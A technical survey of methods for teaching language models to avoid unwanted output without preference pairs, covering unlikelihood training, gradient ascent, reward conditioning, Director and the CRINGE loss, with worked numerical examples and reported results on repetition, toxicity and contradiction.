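# Teaching language models what not to say without preference pairs: unlikelihood training, reward conditioning and negative-aware fine-tuning

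## How likelihood training works, and what a negative signal adds

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build these models mainly by likelihood training, in which they feed the network existing text and adjust it to make each next token in that text more probable. This makes models fluent and gives them a good deal of knowledge, but the training objective has no term for text that a model should avoid, such as insults, dangerous instructions, wrong answers to sums, or one sentence repeated ten times.

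Researchers have proposed many ways to add a negative signal, meaning any part of training that marks an output as unwanted. The most widely used methods need preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Pairs take effort to collect, and in many settings nobody has them. Since about 2019, researchers have also been developing a separate group of methods for learning from bad examples that aren't paired with better ones.

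### The likelihood loss

At every step the network gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Training minimises the sum of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss, called maximum likelihood or cross-entropy, is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and 6.9 for a token to which the model gave one chance in a thousand. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from this loss.

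Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "good", "fine" and "garbage", and the text so far reads "Your essay is". The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the training text continues with "good". Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to its target minus its current probability, where the target is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for the others. With a step size of one, the logit of "good" rises by 0.5 and the other two fall by 0.25 each. After the softmax, the new probabilities are 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16.

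"Garbage" has become less likely, but so has "fine", by exactly the same amount. The loss does not distinguish harmless alternatives from insulting ones, because how far a token's logit falls depends only on how probable the token already was.

That rule can even make the insult more likely. If the probabilities are instead 0.1 for "good", 0.85 for "fine" and 0.05 for "garbage", the same step towards "good" lowers the logit of "fine" sharply and hardly changes the logit of "garbage". The new probabilities are 0.37, 0.55 and 0.07, so "garbage" has become more likely even though the training example did not contain it.

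Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe the loss by the distribution it trains the model towards, which gives the observed token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. They object that a question usually has several correct phrasings, and a target of zero for all but one of them can make a model overconfident and interfere with what it learned earlier. The target is also a poor negative signal because it gives a synonym and a slur the same probability of zero, so it doesn't distinguish acceptable alternatives from harmful ones.

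Perplexity, a standard measure derived from this loss, is the exponential of the average loss per token, usually computed on text held back from training. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among 20 tokens. A rise in perplexity after some new kind of training is a common sign of lost fluency.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q, by summing P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero only when the two match. In the first example, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is about 0.07. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *NFT* that likelihood training minimises the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's.

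### Training on good answers only

Developers apply the likelihood loss twice, first in pretraining on a huge, mixed body of text and then in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a smaller set of chosen example answers. If all the examples are good, one might expect bad answers to become rare on their own.

In a real network, training on one answer can also raise the probability of similar answers, because the same weights produce every logit. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred replies from a dialogue dataset that has a preferred and a rejected reply for every prompt. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose as well, sometimes above that of the preferred ones.

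Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked such curves over several epochs on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The rejected replies became slightly more likely at first and then declined, while random strings of words declined from the start. Ren and Sutherland attribute the difference to two effects. Training indirectly raises the probability of anything that resembles the training answer, but this effect weakens as training proceeds. Training also pushes probabilities down in general, because they must sum to one. The joint rise that Hong and colleagues saw may therefore occur only early in training. The preferred reply to a *different* training question kept becoming more likely throughout. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how SFT strengthens some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

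Filtering is the same approach, but the good answers are collected automatically. In rejection fine-tuning, a model answers each question several times, a checker removes the wrong answers, and SFT continues on the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the objective as the ordinary likelihood objective multiplied by an indicator that keeps only correct answers. A wrong answer therefore contributes nothing, whether it has one error on the last line or is nonsense throughout. If a model solves a hard problem once in 16 attempts, training uses that attempt and discards the other 15, even though each took just as much compute to generate.

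Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, call this "wasted inference". They also say that filtering keeps training stable because its objective is bounded. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar problem with long reasoning traces, where filtering on the final answer removes a large share of the available material.

There is decent evidence that discarded attempts are useful for training in mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the open models Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B only by lowering the probability of wrong answers. This improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, over the starting model for every k up to 256. It often matched or beat reinforcement learning that used both right and wrong answers. Training on right answers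 alone improved the single-attempt score but hurt the score at large k, because the answers had become less varied. Both models had presumably already learned plenty of correct mathematics, and a model without that knowledge might not benefit in the same way.

Training can also use failures without changing the loss. TrajFusion, the method in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), joins failed attempts, reflection prompts and a correct solution into one training text, then applies ordinary SFT. It beat plain rejection fine-tuning across several mathematics benchmarks. But it needs questions on which the model both succeeds and fails, and when all attempts at a question have the same outcome, it falls back to plain filtering.

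### What feedback costs

The easiest negative signal to obtain is a banned token, because a rule can supply it. Welleck and colleagues penalised tokens that had already appeared in the text, which requires no human judgement. Such a rule cannot detect a false claim in a polite, well-written answer.

That requires a person or a program to judge whole answers. A labelled answer is marked good or bad, and a person can label it without reading any other answer. For mathematics or code, a program can often do the labelling. A scored answer has a number, typically from a classifier or a reward model, which is a network that predicts human ratings. Scoring takes little work once the network exists, but people must first provide the ratings, and the network's errors carry over into the scores. A preference pair needs a second answer to the same prompt and a judge to compare the two. *KTO* (Ethayarajh,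 Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes preference data as relatively scarce and expensive, and good-or-bad labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect.

Often the only feedback available is unpaired, meaning labels or scores on single answers. A user who complains about a reply has usually seen only that one. A toxicity classifier may flag a passage of web text, or a program may fail its tests, with no better version to compare. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals attach to individual answers and do not require two answers to the same prompt. A developer can create pairs by sampling more answers, but must then have those judged too, and if every attempt at a question fails, there is no better answer to pair with the worse one.

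Converting pairs into labelled answers is easier than the reverse, and Ethayarajh and colleagues turned n pairs into 2n labelled answers. This loses some information, because the worse answer in a pair is only worse than the other one, and Ren and Sutherland remark that in many cases both are reasonably good.

Preference pairs became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on the pairs, then adjust the language model so that its answers to prompts score higher. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Once a probability has moved more than a set margin from its old value, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective.

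Optimising for reward alone can ruin a model's grammar, so RLHF adds a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, typically the SFT model. RLHF thus contains a negative signal, but Ethayarajh and colleagues describe RLHF as slow and often quite unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has become a popular alternative.

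### Three routes without pairs

The most direct way to train on bad text is to lower its probability, p. One can minimise log p, which amounts to gradient ascent on the usual loss, −log p, or minimise the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which, unlike log p, cannot fall below zero.

Another approach is to keep the bad text in the training set but label it. The model trains on all the text by ordinary likelihood, with a quality label before each example, and at generation time the user's software supplies the best label. Conditional SFT and Quark both work this way, with Quark using reward tokens as the labels.

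The most recent method is negative-aware fine-tuning, which uses the model being trained to define a second model, one of the wrong answers. Fitting this second model to the wrong answers by ordinary likelihood training then improves the model of the right answers.

Minimising log p is the seemingly natural opposite of likelihood training, but the loss has no lower bound, a flaw that shaped much of the later work. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers log p by 4.6, and cutting it from there to one in a million lowers it by another 4.6, so training can always reduce the loss further. According to Le Roux and colleagues, this drives logits towards minus infinity and the model eventually degenerates.

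Wang, Wang and colleagues add, in the 2026 revision of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, that the loss specifies no target. The framework of Xie and colleagues makes this concrete by assigning an implied target to any loss on a token. For log p, the implied target of the bad token is 2p − 1. Whenever p is below one half, this is a negative probability, which no model can reach.

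The damage depends on where the bad text comes from. On-policy data are sampled from the current model, while off-policy data come from people, another model or an earlier version. With on-policy data, the model rarely produces a bad answer again once it has become improbable, so training rarely lowers its probability further. A fixed dataset keeps supplying the same bad answer, so training keeps lowering its probability after the model has stopped producing it. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, raising the probability of right answers and lowering that of wrong ones with no safeguard, accuracy fell substantially as the data became more off-policy.

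### Judging a negative signal

Even a small rate of unwanted output after training matters, because people use models many times. A model that produces an insult in 1% of its replies has a 63% chance of producing at least one insult in 100 independent replies.

A model can avoid insults by always returning an empty string, so an evaluation also needs to check whether training has made the model less useful. Perplexity, accuracy on unrelated tasks and the variety of the answers help show this, and the KL divergence from the reference model shows how far the trained model has moved from it.

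Probabilities sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others. Take the three tokens again, now at 0.6 for "good", 0.3 for "fine" and 0.1 for "garbage", and apply one training step to lower log p of "garbage". "Garbage" drops to 0.03 and "good" rises to 0.71, but "fine" also falls, to 0.26, even though it wasn't penalised. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect: most of the removed probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely, and the effect is worst when the penalised output was improbable to begin with. This is harmless or even useful if the most likely output is a good answer, but if it is a stock phrase, the model may start repeating itself.

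That analysis describes a single update. Wang and colleagues tracked negative updates through whole training runs and confirmed that training on bad examples alone steers a model towards stable alternatives. When the model also trains on good examples, the effect depends on the algorithm. Under PPO, they found that the negative updates did not steer the model towards stable alternatives but mainly offset the positive updates, which may help keep the model's answers varied.

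## Unlikelihood training on repeated text

Welleck and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves, an obvious fault in the models of 2019. Their baseline model, asked to continue a passage about a song with lyrics in several languages, wrote "Portuguese" over and over until it reached the length limit. Other continuations repeated a whole sentence, or repeated one with only the date changed.

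How severe the repetition gets depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, which breaks up many loops. Nucleus sampling, a common variant, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

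Under greedy search, 43% of the four-word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also favoured repetition when predicting each next word of human text. Its top prediction had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. Its predictions included about 11,600 different words, while the human text had 18,900. These figures also appear in the final version of the paper, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2020).

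They attribute repetition to the likelihood loss, for two reasons. It scores the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first, although greedy and beam search depend on the top of the ranking. It also trains the model only to predict the next word of human text, so the model is never trained to continue its own text, where one poor choice leads to another. Their evidence is that a different loss reduces repetition, which doesn't show that the likelihood loss caused it. The training data may matter too. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that several apparently different remedies all work by penalising repetition in the training data.

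### The token-level loss

At each position in the training text, the method needs a set of negative candidates, meaning tokens that the model should not produce there. Welleck and colleagues used every token that had already appeared in the text, except the true next token. The loss at that position is

−log p(true next token) − α × the sum of log(1 − p(c)) over all candidates c.

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and α = 0 gives ordinary likelihood training. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", the candidates are the five words already in the text. With α = 1, a probability of 0.6 for "cat" adds 0.92 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01.

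The penalty uses probabilities the network has already computed. It also lowers the probability of very common words, because they appear in almost every context. Welleck and colleagues wanted this effect because their model overused such words.

The rule is crude, though, because articles and people's names should recur, and it penalises them everywhere except at the exact positions where the training text uses them. At those positions the likelihood term raises their probability, so the model learns a compromise between the penalty and the likelihood term.

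### The gradient on the logits

Let p be the probability of one bad token and q the probability of any other token. Under the softmax, the derivative of p is p(1 − p) with respect to the bad token's logit and −pq with respect to the other token's logit. The derivative of the loss −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), so the loss has gradient p on the bad token's logit and −pq/(1 − p) on the other token's logit. Gradient descent therefore lowers the bad token's logit by p and raises every other logit by that token's own probability times p/(1 − p).

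Suppose the target has a probability of 0.2, a repeated word has 0.6 and a third word has 0.2. With α = 1 and a step size of 1, p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for the repeated word, and the logits change as follows.

| Token | Probability | Likelihood part | Unlikelihood part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Repeated word | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Third word | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

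After the softmax, the three probabilities are 0.60, 0.18 and 0.22. Plain likelihood training would have given 0.47, 0.35 and 0.17, so the penalty lowers the repeated word's probability much further, to 0.18 instead of 0.35.

The third word's probability now rises, whereas plain likelihood training would have lowered it. This happens whenever the repeated word's probability is above 1/(1 + α), which is one half when α is 1. The increase makes sense if the model was stuck on one word and the alternatives should be more likely. But the loss has no information about the third word, so it would raise the probability of an insult just as it would that of a synonym.

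With several candidates, the penalties can work against each other. Suppose one repeated word has a probability of 0.8 and another has 0.05. The likelihood term and the second word's own penalty each lower the second word's logit by 0.05, but the penalty on the first word raises it by 0.05 × 4, or 0.2. The second word's logit therefore rises by 0.1 overall, even though that word is also being penalized.

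The loss also fits Xie and colleagues' framework of implied targets. Its implied target is the model's current distribution with the bad token removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one, so the bad token's target probability is zero and every other token's is q/(1 − p). The loss equals the KL divergence of this target from the current distribution. Gradient ascent has no such target once p is below one half.

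### Why gradient ascent is less stable

Minimising log p lowers the bad token's logit by 1 − p and raises every other logit by its own probability. The unlikelihood update is these same changes multiplied by p/(1 − p), so the two losses push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength.

| Probability of the bad token | Unlikelihood push on its logit | Gradient ascent push |
|---|---|---|
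| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

Unlikelihood training pushes a token's probability down strongly while the model is likely to produce it, and more weakly as that probability falls. Gradient ascent instead pushes hardest on tokens that the model has almost stopped producing. Unlikelihood training also limits the squeezing effect, because it barely changes the model's predictions when the penalised token is already improbable.

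A vocabulary of two tokens shows how far apart the losses end up. Start the bad token at 0.5 and take 1,000 steps of size one. With unlikelihood, its probability ends up near 1 in 2,000, and the two logits are less than 8 apart. With gradient ascent, the gap grows by almost 2 at every step and reaches about 2,000, which is a probability with over 800 zeros after the decimal point. A real network uses the same weights for all its logits, so a push that never fades keeps disturbing text that has nothing to do with the bad token. (Sustained gradient ascent does make models collapse in practice, as later work on unpaired negative examples found.)

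Some researchers worry about the opposite end, where p is close to one. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that the unlikelihood loss goes to infinity there and its gradient is largest, which can destabilise training on tokens such as punctuation and spaces. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, keep α small because they expect a large value to make gradients vanish or explode.

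The unlikelihood loss goes to infinity as the bad token's probability p approaches 1, but its gradient on the logits stays bounded. For the bad token's logit, the gradient is p, which is never more than 1. The loss pushes up every other token's logit by that token's probability times p/(1 − p). This factor grows without limit, but the other tokens' probabilities add up to only 1 − p, so the increases add up to p. A large α is risky because it multiplies all of these gradients, which can then outweigh the likelihood term.

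*Negative Self-Distillation* makes another objection that seems to me… stronger

 than the one about gradients. Ordinary grammatical tokens can end up among the candidates, and because the push equals p, the loss hits hardest the tokens that the model is surest of. A comma predicted at 0.99 gets almost the full push, while a doubtful word at 0.2 gets a fifth of it. A mistake in the list of candidates does most damage where the model was most confident and perhaps right.

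### Penalising the model's own loops

The token-level loss is applied to human text, which contains few loops, so Welleck and colleagues added a sequence-level version that trains on text the model generates. The model takes the first 50 words of a passage and continues it for 100 words by greedy search. A program then looks for n-grams (runs of n tokens) that have already occurred. Each token in a repeated n-gram becomes the only negative candidate at its position, but the first occurrence is not penalized.

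The training data is on-policy, meaning it is sampled from the current model, so penalties become rarer as the model stops looping. The sequence-level update has no correct next token to promote, so the probability taken from penalized tokens spreads over the alternatives. To keep the model fluent, about half of the fine-tuning updates use the original training loss.

Welleck and colleagues tested this by training a 16-layer Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles totaling over 100 million words. The main training took up to 150,000 updates, and the sequence-level fine-tuning took only 1,500. They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicate another sequence in the same continuation.

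| Training | Repetition, greedy search | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| Likelihood, then sequence-level | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | .006 | – |

The combined method brought repetition close to the human level. It raised perplexity by about 4% and left next-word accuracy at 39.5%. The sequence-level loss alone removed most of the repetition under both kinds of search without raising perplexity.

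Crowdworkers preferred the combined model to the likelihood model 82% of the time (41 wins to 9) when both used beam search, the setting in which the baseline repeats itself most. Against the baseline with nucleus sampling, the combined model won 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred the combined model more clearly, by 30 to 6.

Sampling alone removes most exact repetition. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9, the likelihood model's repetition was .015. The combined model's was .0007, below the .006 found in human text. People repeat phrases for good reasons, so a figure below theirs isn't obviously an improvement.

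Welleck and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 with the sequence-level loss. Repetition fell from .506 to .042, and perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49. But a copy fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text by likelihood alone reached a perplexity of 15.82, with repetition still at .460. Part of the perplexity gap may arise because the unlikelihood run used some of its updates for the penalty, but the penalty seems to reduce fluency more here than in the main experiment.

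### Finding the bad token

Repetition suits the unlikelihood loss unusually well because a program can find the exact tokens to penalize by comparing strings. Finding them is harder in a false claim or a cruel remark, because most of the words are harmless in other contexts.

Unlikelihood training reduces repetition more when the penalties target repeated tokens, but random penalties can also help. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in each continuation, repetition under greedy search fell from .429 to .253, compared with .130 for targeted penalties. Random penalties may work because so much of a looping text is repetition. When they penalised 90% of the tokens, greedy repetition went back up to .434.

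Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, tried to avoid using marked tokens. They added a policy-gradient step, a form of reinforcement learning that scores a whole continuation and raises its probability if the score is above the batch average, or lowers it if the score is below. The score was one minus the share of repeated four-token sequences. Training alternated between this step, ordinary likelihood and sequence-level unlikelihood.

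On a small GPT-2 with greedy search, repetition fell from .056 with unlikelihood alone to between .005 and .009, at about the same perplexity. The .056 figure varied a good deal between runs, and the methods were nearly equal under nucleus sampling at 0.9. Lagutin and colleagues also report that PPO made perplexity unstable and that rewards on single tokens worked less well than one reward for the whole text. They suggested using a classifier's toxicity score as the reward, but left that for future work. The Quark paper later compared its reward-token method with unlikelihood training for reducing repetition.

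In *Joint Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues at Microsoft kept the marked tokens but changed what the program looks for. Their model turns bullet points into paragraphs. Its repetition results resemble the original ones: .506 under likelihood, .394 with the token-level loss and .059 with the sequence-level loss. The sequence-level loss was about 29 times slower, at 729 seconds per 100 steps against 25.

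For content moderation, unlikelihood training penalised any token in the model's output that formed part of a phrase on a blocklist of phrases two to ten tokens long. The number of outputs containing such phrases fell from 119 to 84, a 29% drop, which is far weaker than the effect on repetition.

One of their examples shows another problem. The bullet points were about Malta's abortion law, and "abortion" was on the blocklist. The trained model avoided the word but wrote that it is "illegal to carry out an unplanned pregnancy without the consent of the mother" and that in other countries doctors end pregnancies after delivery. The loss removed the word, but the topic was still in the input, and the model had no acceptable way to write about it.

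### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The loss is still in use, mostly as one part of a larger method. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reasoning models that repeat the same steps until they reach the length limit. Before training, the researchers collect such outputs from the model, look for segments that occur at least three times, and use the third occurrence to locate the text to penalise. During training, all the text before the repeated segment serves as context, and the penalty applies only to the segment itself.

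The dataset is fixed and off-policy, which would be dangerous with gradient ascent but is much less so with unlikelihood training, because its push against unwanted text weakens as that text becomes less likely. On three mathematics competitions, the full method beat its starting point by 4.84, 3.73 and 1.32 percentage points for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These gains also reflect a second new loss, which teaches the model when to stop.

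Mu and colleagues go further from the original use and penalise every token of the model's confident wrong answers to mathematics problems. Most steps in such an answer may be sound, so this penalty is much less precise than one on a repeated phrase. They trained one version only on correct answers to which the model gave low probability, and another with the penalty added. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, average single-attempt accuracy was 26.2% without the penalty and 25.6% with it, against 20.2% for ordinary SFT. For the 7B model, it was 38.8% without the penalty and 37.0% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing which correct answers to train on. Mu and colleagues value the penalty mainly because it keeps the answers varied before reinforcement learning begins.

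The sequence-level version is harder to use on large models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies repetition in pruned language models, uses only the token-level loss as a baseline because memory limits make sequence-level training difficult on models such as LLaMA.

Repetition now often includes phrases that a model overuses across separate texts, as well as loops within one text. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) studied such phrases across thousands of texts. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. A rule that looks only at earlier tokens in the same text can't detect this overuse, so they compared the model's word counts with those of human text and made a list of phrases to suppress.

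Their training method also works on single tokens, but it specifies which tokens should gain probability. Whenever the model begins a listed phrase, a program records the phrase's first token as rejected and several plausible alternatives as chosen. Training raises the alternatives' logits above the rejected token's by a set margin and then stops. Another penalty keeps all the other logits near their original values.

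On Gemma 3 12B, this removed 83 to 92% of the listed phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO on the same data removed 80 to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Paech and colleagues didn't test unlikelihood training, so their results don't show how much the named alternatives add to a plain penalty. Naming alternatives does address the weakness in the three-token example, where the penalty raised the third word's probability regardless of whether it was a good choice.

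## Penalising disliked replies in dialogue: unlikelihood and the CRINGE loss

When someone marks a chatbot's reply as bad, the label covers every token in it, and most of those tokens are harmless. Suppose a model gave the five words of the reply "You are a complete idiot" probabilities of 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.25. The unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p), pushes down each token's logit in proportion to its probability p, so "are" receives more than three times the push that "idiot" does, and "idiot" receives only about 14% of the total.

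Likelihood training on good replies repairs some of this damage. Good replies also contain "You are a", so the training raises the probability of those words again, but it rarely does so for "idiot", which few good replies contain. This only works if the good replies cover similar situations and the weight α on the penalty isn't too large.

### Copied and over-used words

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the unlikelihood loss from plain text to dialogue in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They started from a Transformer pretrained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments and built separate negative examples for several faults.

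A program can easily detect two of these faults. Copying is reusing an n-gram from earlier in the conversation, and repetition is reusing one from earlier in the same reply. As in the sequence-level loss for plain text, the penalty applies only to these n-grams in the model's own output.

On ConvAI2, a set of small-talk dialogues between people with assigned personas, training with both penalties reduced the share of copied n-grams in a reply by 69%, from .1131 to .0352. Repetition within replies fell by 89%. F1, which measures word overlap with a human reply, fell slightly, from .199 to .193.

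The effect was larger on ELI5, where the model writes long answers to questions. The repetition penalty alone reduced the share of duplicate n-grams in the answers from 61.7% to 5.5%. F1 rose from .130 to .182, while perplexity went from 21.0 to 21.4. F1 probably rose so much because most of each baseline answer was repetition. In a blind comparison, people also judged the new answers to be better.

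Results on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the model discusses a topic with access to an encyclopedia passage, show how the penalties interact.

| Training | Copying | Repetition | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | .441 | .014 | .368 | 8.3 |
| Copying penalty | .229 | .037 | .346 | 8.8 |
| Repetition penalty | .426 | .001 | .371 | 8.3 |
| Both | .313 | .009 | .358 | 8.5 |
| Human replies | .160 | .001 | – | – |

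The copying penalty nearly halved copying but made the model repeat itself more than twice as often. The loss only lowers the probability of the marked tokens, and some of the freed probability seems to have gone to repetition. Some copying is also correct in this task. People copy a fair amount themselves, because a good answer often needs the passage's own words.

To penalise over-used words, Li and colleagues kept a running count of the words in the model's recent replies. They weighted each word's penalty by p(model) × log(p(model)/p(human)), where p(model) and p(human) are the word's shares of the model's output and of human text. A word that makes up 5% of the model's output and 3% of human text gets a weight of 0.026. A rarer word with shares of 0.1% and 0.05% gets only 0.0007, although the model over-uses it by a larger factor.

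The most common words, which account for 40% of human usage, made up 49.1% of the baseline's output. With α at 1,000, their share dropped to 39.9%, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4 and F1 fell to .174. More than half of the freed share went to medium-frequency words, which then exceeded the human level, while the rarest words rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%, compared with 10% in human usage. With α at 100, the most common words made up 43.0% of the output, perplexity was 12.5 and F1 was .190.

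### Contradictions

A program can't detect contradictions by comparing strings, so Li and colleagues had to penalise every token of a contradictory reply. They used Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people labelled as contradicting, agreeing or neutral (unrelated). Agreeing and neutral pairs served as good examples for likelihood training, and contradicting pairs served as bad examples.

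They then measured the perplexity of held-out replies, and how often the model gave a neutral reply a lower perplexity than a contradicting one.

| Test and training | Perplexity, neutral | Perplexity, contradicting | Neutral reply favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, likelihood | 36.7 | 12.5 | 18% |
| Two sentences, unlikelihood | 39.4 | 248.9 | 78% |
| Full dialogue, likelihood | 45.1 | 35.9 | 37% |
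| Full dialogue, unlikelihood | 40.3 | 63.5 | 70% |

The likelihood model favoured contradictions, probably because they share many words with the sentence they contradict. Unlikelihood training reversed this, and perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9 in the two-sentence version.

The model could still use ordinary words because the penalty depends on context. Training with the penalty raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they don't like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when they had said they do. The good examples contain the same words as the bad ones, so the model can lower its loss only by learning when each sentence fits.

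The method worked less well when the error was a single word. In one example, a speaker said they had worked in real estate for 12 years, and the contradicting reply repeated the sentence almost exactly but changed the number to fifteen. The reply's perplexity rose only from 3.1 to 17.6.

These tests measure how the model scores replies that people wrote, not how often it contradicts itself in its own replies. The weaker results on full dialogues also suggest that the two-sentence figures overstate the method's benefit. The unlikelihood model trained on the good Dialogue NLI pairs as well, and the baseline did not. This extra training can't easily explain a perplexity of 249 on contradictions, but it may account for part of the improvement in choosing between replies.

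### Director: a classifier inside the model

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, kept the likelihood loss and gave the model a second output layer. The usual layer predicts the next token, and the new one is a classifier that estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that the text is acceptable if that token comes next. Training alternates between ordinary text for the first layer and labelled text for the second, and both layers share the rest of the network.

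To generate a token, the software multiplies the two outputs and rescales the results to sum to one:

P(token) ∝ P(token | language model) × P(acceptable | token)^γ

The exponent γ sets the classifier's influence. Suppose the language model gives "idiot" 0.6 and "friend" 0.4, while the classifier gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With γ = 1 the products are 0.12 and 0.36, so the final probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75.

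For safety and contradiction, every token in the training data gets the label of its reply, so "are" in an insulting reply still counts as bad. This does less harm than it would in unlikelihood training. Ordinary words, which are about equally common in good and bad replies, get similar middling scores, so multiplying by the scores hardly changes their order. The classifier's training can still disturb the language model through the shared weights, and Arora and colleagues saw perplexity rise slightly in some experiments.

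Director was tested for safety on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, to which the baseline tended to give toxic replies. A separate classifier judged 90.3% of Director's replies safe, against 60.7% of the baseline's. Director's F1 on ConvAI2 was almost the same as the baseline's, at .156 against .159. Human judges rated fewer replies safe than the classifier did for both models, with 107 of 150 (71%) for Director and 54 of 150 (36%) for the baseline.

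Director did better than token-level unlikelihood on repetition, where a program can label individual tokens, and slightly worse than sequence-level unlikelihood. But it requires developers to change the model's architecture and combine two outputs whenever the model runs.

### The CRINGE loss

In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that changes only the training loss. CRINGE is short for "contrastive iterative negative generation". Good replies get the usual likelihood loss. For each token of a bad reply, training works as follows.

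1. The model computes the logits for that position, given the conversation and the reply so far.
2. The program takes the five tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the bad token itself.
3. It samples one of these five according to their probabilities. This token becomes the positive alternative.
4. It applies a loss that compares the two logits, s⁻ for the bad token and s⁺ for the alternative:

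L = −log[exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻))] = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

The total loss is the likelihood loss on good replies plus α times this term on bad ones. The term approaches zero as the alternative's logit rises above the bad token's, so it is bounded below, like the unlikelihood loss.

With α = 1, a gradient step of size one on the loss lowers the bad token's logit by p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺), where p⁻ and p⁺ are the probabilities of the bad token and the sampled alternative. It raises the alternative's logit by the same amount and leaves all other logits unchanged. For example, suppose "idiot" is the bad token and the program samples "friend" as the alternative. The step changes the model's next-word probabilities as shown below.

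| Next word | Before | After unlikelihood | After CRINGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | .500 | .324 | .260 |
| friend | .300 | .433 | .545 |
| genius | .150 | .186 | .146 |
| banana | .050 | .056 | .049 |

Unlikelihood raises the probability of every other word, including "banana", while CRINGE gives all the freed probability to "friend" and slightly lowers that of the other two words. Jiang and colleagues had argued earlier that unlikelihood can promote undesirable tokens in this way, and Adolphs and colleagues took up their argument.

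The table shows a single draw, though, and the program would sample "banana" a tenth of the time. Averaged over many draws, CRINGE raises the logit of "banana" by 0.09, compared with 0.05 under unlikelihood. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the cut-off keeps poor words down because only the top five tokens can have their logits raised.

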